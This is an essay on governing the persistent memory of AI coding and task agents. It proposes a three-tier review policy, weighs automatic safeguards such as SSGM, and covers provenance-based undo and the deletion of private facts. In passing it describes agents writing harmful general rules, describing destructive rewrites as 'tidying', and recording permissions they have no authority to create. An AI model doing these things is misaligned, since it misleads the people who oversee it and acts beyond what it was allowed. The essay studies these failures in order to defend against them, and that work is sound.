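Qi and colleagues compared methods of sorting 120 proposed memories from their own project, to which people had assigned correct decisions. When GPT-5.5 sorted them, 10% of those it saved automatically should not have been saved, and it left 38% for people to decide. A simple rule that sent every memory without independent evidence to a person cut the errors to 3% but left 49% for people. Whether the time the model saves is worth the extra errors depends on how much harm a false memory would do. The figures assume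 that people would decide correctly.

Errors in memory often go unnoticed because a bad note may not cause an immediate failure, as a bad command can. Review before adoption gives someone a chance to find these errors early, though it won't catch all of them. In an example from Floyd, an agent proposes a rule that approves all refunds below a certain amount. The rule clears last month's queue quickly in a test, and a person accepts it. Three weeks later, more customers are disputing their charges with their banks. The reviewer had seen the exact change, but the test measured only speed and same-day satisfaction. Someone also has to check a rule's results weeks after adopting it.

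Another reason to review notes is that they affect later sessions. If every session loads a bad rule, a team with 20 sessions a day could use it 100 times in a working week. But review also delays useful notes. A warning written on Monday and approved on Friday can't prevent any failures in between, so holding back every note would lose much of the benefit of memory.

Finally, the model that writes a note is a poor choice as its only judge. In *SelfMem* (2026), the agent checks its own drafts for source support, outdated values and contradictions. That is a sensible first pass, but an agent that misunderstood a conversation may misunderstand it again. Zhu and colleagues found that a separate model can do better. But a second model usually can't add information that is in neither the transcript nor the store, so I would save the person's time for questions that need such information.

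Users can supervise an agent by watching it and interrupting when necessary, but not when a job rewrites its notes overnight with nobody watching. The Decoder reports an Anthropic study in which new Claude Code users let about 20% of sessions run with automatic approval of every action, compared with over 40% for experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted more often, at about 9% compared with 5%. This suggests that they had changed how they supervised Claude rather than simply stopped, but they could see it working.

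### A policy with three tiers

These considerations support sorting changes by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it.

| Change | When it takes effect | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Routine facts about one project, such as a file's location | Immediately, with a link to the source | Checks one in ten afterwards |
| Deletions, merges and general rules | After a batch review | Compares the old text, the new text and the source |
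| Permissions, standing instructions and anything that leaves the machine | After individual approval | Confirms the wording, who authorised it and when it expires |

Routine facts can take effect immediately because they are numerous and usually easy to correct. If a note gives the wrong folder for the test files, the model won't find them there in the next session and can look elsewhere. The source link lets an auditor check the note in seconds. Since Claude Code eventually deletes transcripts, the system should save the relevant passage as well as the link.

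Deletions need a batch review because a later reader can't question an entry that is no longer there. Rewrites that remove a condition, a date or a speaker need the same review, even if the model describes them as tidying. General rules need it too, because one mistaken inference can affect many tasks. Reviewing in batches also lets the reviewer compare a rule with related rules and ask what evidence would overturn it.

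Permissions and standing instructions need individual approval because the model has no authority to create them. A standing instruction is an order from a person that applies until someone withdraws it, such as "never call the production database directly". The approver must be able to grant the permission. If neither Priya nor her colleague can waive the security review, the colleague can't make the waiver valid by clicking "approve" on the assistant's note. Human approval might avoid some of the lost work that EAL-Bench's source filter caused, because a person can accept a valid permission that the filter would have deleted.

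Restrictions, unlike permissions, should take effect before the approver confirms their wording. If an approver says that the caterer's budget no longer covers coffee, the agent should stop ordering coffee at once, and the approver can confirm the new wording later. Waiting for confirmation could let the agent spend money without permission, which is worse than delaying an order by mistake.

Individual approval also suits anything that leaves the machine, such as a push to a server or a note in a store shared with colleagues, because other people may act on it before the author notices a mistake. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai lets Claude write his code without asking for approval, but he checks each item himself when Claude reviews a pull request for him, because that work affects other teams. Anthropic also still recommends personal review for high-stakes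 changes to live systems.

Suppose the day's 100 writes consist of 85 routine facts, 12 deletions or general rules, and 3 permissions or outgoing changes. At 30 seconds for each sampled fact and one minute for each of the other 15 writes, review takes about 19 minutes. If those 15 need two minutes each, it takes about 34. These proportions are invented, and a team that changes permissions all day would have much more to review.

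Software should do as much of the sorting as possible without relying on the model's description of its own edit. It can detect a removed line, a write to a file that every session loads, or a destination outside the machine. It can also flag edits that remove words such as "only", "unless" and "until". It will miss some general rules that look like facts, and the sample is partly meant to catch these.

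The third tier should also have no option to learn from past approvals. memorywire has an optional feature that starts allowing a type of change automatically after a person has made the same decision several times. If a user approves 97% of requests more or less at random, there is a 74% chance that the first ten decisions will all be approvals. The software would then allow later changes of that type automatically, even though the user had approved the earlier ones out of habit.

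Edits by people need some checking too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a user who edits memory by hand can introduce an inconsistency that no validation step will catch. For example, a user might change the release day in one note and overlook the merged checklist that still lists Friday. Searching for other notes on the same subject would catch this.

### Automatic safeguards and a practitioner's rule

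Lam and colleagues propose a framework called SSGM, for Stability and Safety-Governed Memory, which puts software between the agent and its store. None of its four safeguards requires a person:

- Before saving a note, the software checks whether it contradicts a protected set of core facts.
- Before an agent reads a note, the software checks where it came from and whether it is still fresh.
- The software limits each user or agent to the notes it may read.
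- A log that nobody can alter keeps the original observations, so the system can correct its notes or restore an earlier state.

The first check would stop a note that contradicts "never call the production database directly" if that instruction is among the core facts. It would pass "Always use the longer timeout" unless a core fact set a different limit. It could reject a true change, such as a user's new address, because the new address contradicts the old one. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this problem and have no general way to tell an update from an error. Under the tiered policy, a contradiction would be a reason to show the note to a person rather than discard it. SSGM's formula for writing only adds notes to the store, so it doesn't cover deletions.

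The freshness check has a less obvious weakness. It assigns each note a weight that falls with the time since its last successful retrieval:

> weight = exp(−(time since last use / η)^κ)

Here η sets how quickly a note loses weight and κ sets the shape of the decline. With η at 30 days and κ at 1, a note that no session has used for 90 days has a weight of about 5%. A vital but rarely used warning could disappear, while a wrong rule that sessions retrieve every morning would keep a high weight. It would be better to base the weight on the time since someone last confirmed the note.

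Nobody has yet tested the SSGM design as a whole, and according to the paper, its checks are likely to slow the agent down. The log is its most useful part here, because batch reviewers and auditors both need an original record to compare with the notes. The other checks could sort changes for people, but they can't determine whether Priya had the right to waive a review.

*Your AI assistant's memory should belong to you* describes a practitioner's rule that comes closer to the tiered policy. The practitioner keeps project decisions in files under version control and treats the notes that Claude Code and other tools write as a "capture buffer", or material to review. At a regular checkpoint, the practitioner checks useful notes against their source and copies them into the project's record, which takes precedence if a note conflicts with it. The raw notes stay where they are. Floyd, by contrast,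 recommends keeping the lesson and discarding the transcript, which would leave a reviewer with nothing to check the lesson against.

The rule protects the official record well, but it doesn't stop the system from using unreviewed notes. Claude Code loads the start of MEMORY.md in the next session, whether or not anyone has looked at it. A note that records a false permission could therefore cause harm before a reviewer rejects it. The tiered policy would keep the note out of use until someone had reviewed it.

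The same author also found that a review can easily miss notes. A first check of the computer turned up 17 memory files in one directory, and a wider search found 18 more in five others. Any review should therefore start with a list of every place where the tools save notes.

The author's check on a saved decision is worth copying. A person opens a fresh session, asks the assistant to find and explain the decision without revealing the answer in the question, and compares the response with the record. In the example, the decision is that the system may process an uploaded file only after marking the upload complete. If the assistant omits that condition, the note has failed, even if the file contains the right words.

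### What undo can't reverse

Restoring a file changes what later sessions read, but doesn't undo what earlier sessions did. If a company removes the refund rule, three weeks of refunds will still have gone out. To repair the damage, someone has to find the sessions that used the rule. memorywire logs every search of the memory, which would help identify them. A system that loads whole files at the start of a session needs to record which version each session received.

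Those sessions may also have written new notes influenced by the bad one. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore treats recovery as covering everything known to be derived from a bad record, including summaries, rules and saved plans. Provenance, a record of where each note came from, allows more selective repair than restoring an old copy of the whole store. In Munirathinam's tests on stores with planted false notes, it was the most effective aid to recovery.

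### Deleting a fact and its descendants

Removing private information raises the same problem. In an example from *Forget the Lineage* (2026), Alice gives an assistant her door code, and the assistant saves it as a fact and in a summary of the day. If she later asks the assistant to forget her message, deleting the message leaves both copies. In the paper's experiments, a small model copied 14 of 35 planted secrets verbatim into at least one derived memory.

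*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) defines deletion to include everything derived from the deleted content, and proposes recording provenance so that software can find this derived material. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests a controlled version of this approach. Deleting only the source could leave information in a derived note, from which a model recovered it. Following the provenance links removed that note and kept unrelated ones. However, the benchmark had a complete set of links, and software could not use this method on summaries stored without their sources.

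Some facts don't appear in any single note. *MemCut* (2026) describes a user who wants an assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by its chief financial officer's wife. The assistant can infer this from separate messages about the hiring, the ownership, the marriage and the officer's identity, with two messages supporting each link. In one trial, the system deleted two messages from different links, so every link still had support and the assistant could still infer the fact. Deleting both messages about the hiring would have prevented this.

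Deleting every note linked to a forgotten turn can also remove far too much. If a model reads its earlier summaries whenever it writes a new one, each note may depend on more than a hundred turns of conversation. *Forget the Lineage* reports that forgetting 1% of the turns would then erase 74.8% of the derived memories. This is because a note that depends on 137 turns has only about a 25% chance that none of them falls in a random 1%. Rebuilding the affected notes from the remaining transcripts would save more of them, but it takes computation and works only if those transcripts still exist. The risk of losing so many notes is also a reason to write each one from a few identifiable passages.

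Deleting private information conflicts with the advice to keep original records. A log that nobody can alter is useful for correcting a wrong rule such as "Always use the longer timeout", but it would also preserve Alice's door code. By default, memorywire hides a deleted note but keeps it for the audit trail, and it offers permanent deletion for legal requests. Hiding works for a wrong rule, because a reviewer may want to know how it arose, but a door code needs to be permanently deleted from the notes, the log and the backups.

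*Forget the Lineage* uses encryption to reach copies that ordinary deletion misses. Each memory's key depends on the keys to the memories it came from, so destroying a source's key can also make the memories derived from it unreadable. In a test where an attacker had every file and all the current keys, ordinary deletion left all 35 secrets recoverable. Giving each memory a separate key left 22 recoverable, and linked keys left none.

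Even after a complete deletion, a later job could save the fact again if it turns up in another conversation. A list of forbidden facts would prevent this, but it would have to contain the facts. *AfterDeleteBench* instead stores a keyed fingerprint, a code that lets software recognise an exact entry without keeping it in readable form. The software can then block "door code: 74200" if a model tries to save it again, but it wouldn't recognise a reworded version such as "Alice's code is her old postcode followed by two zeros".
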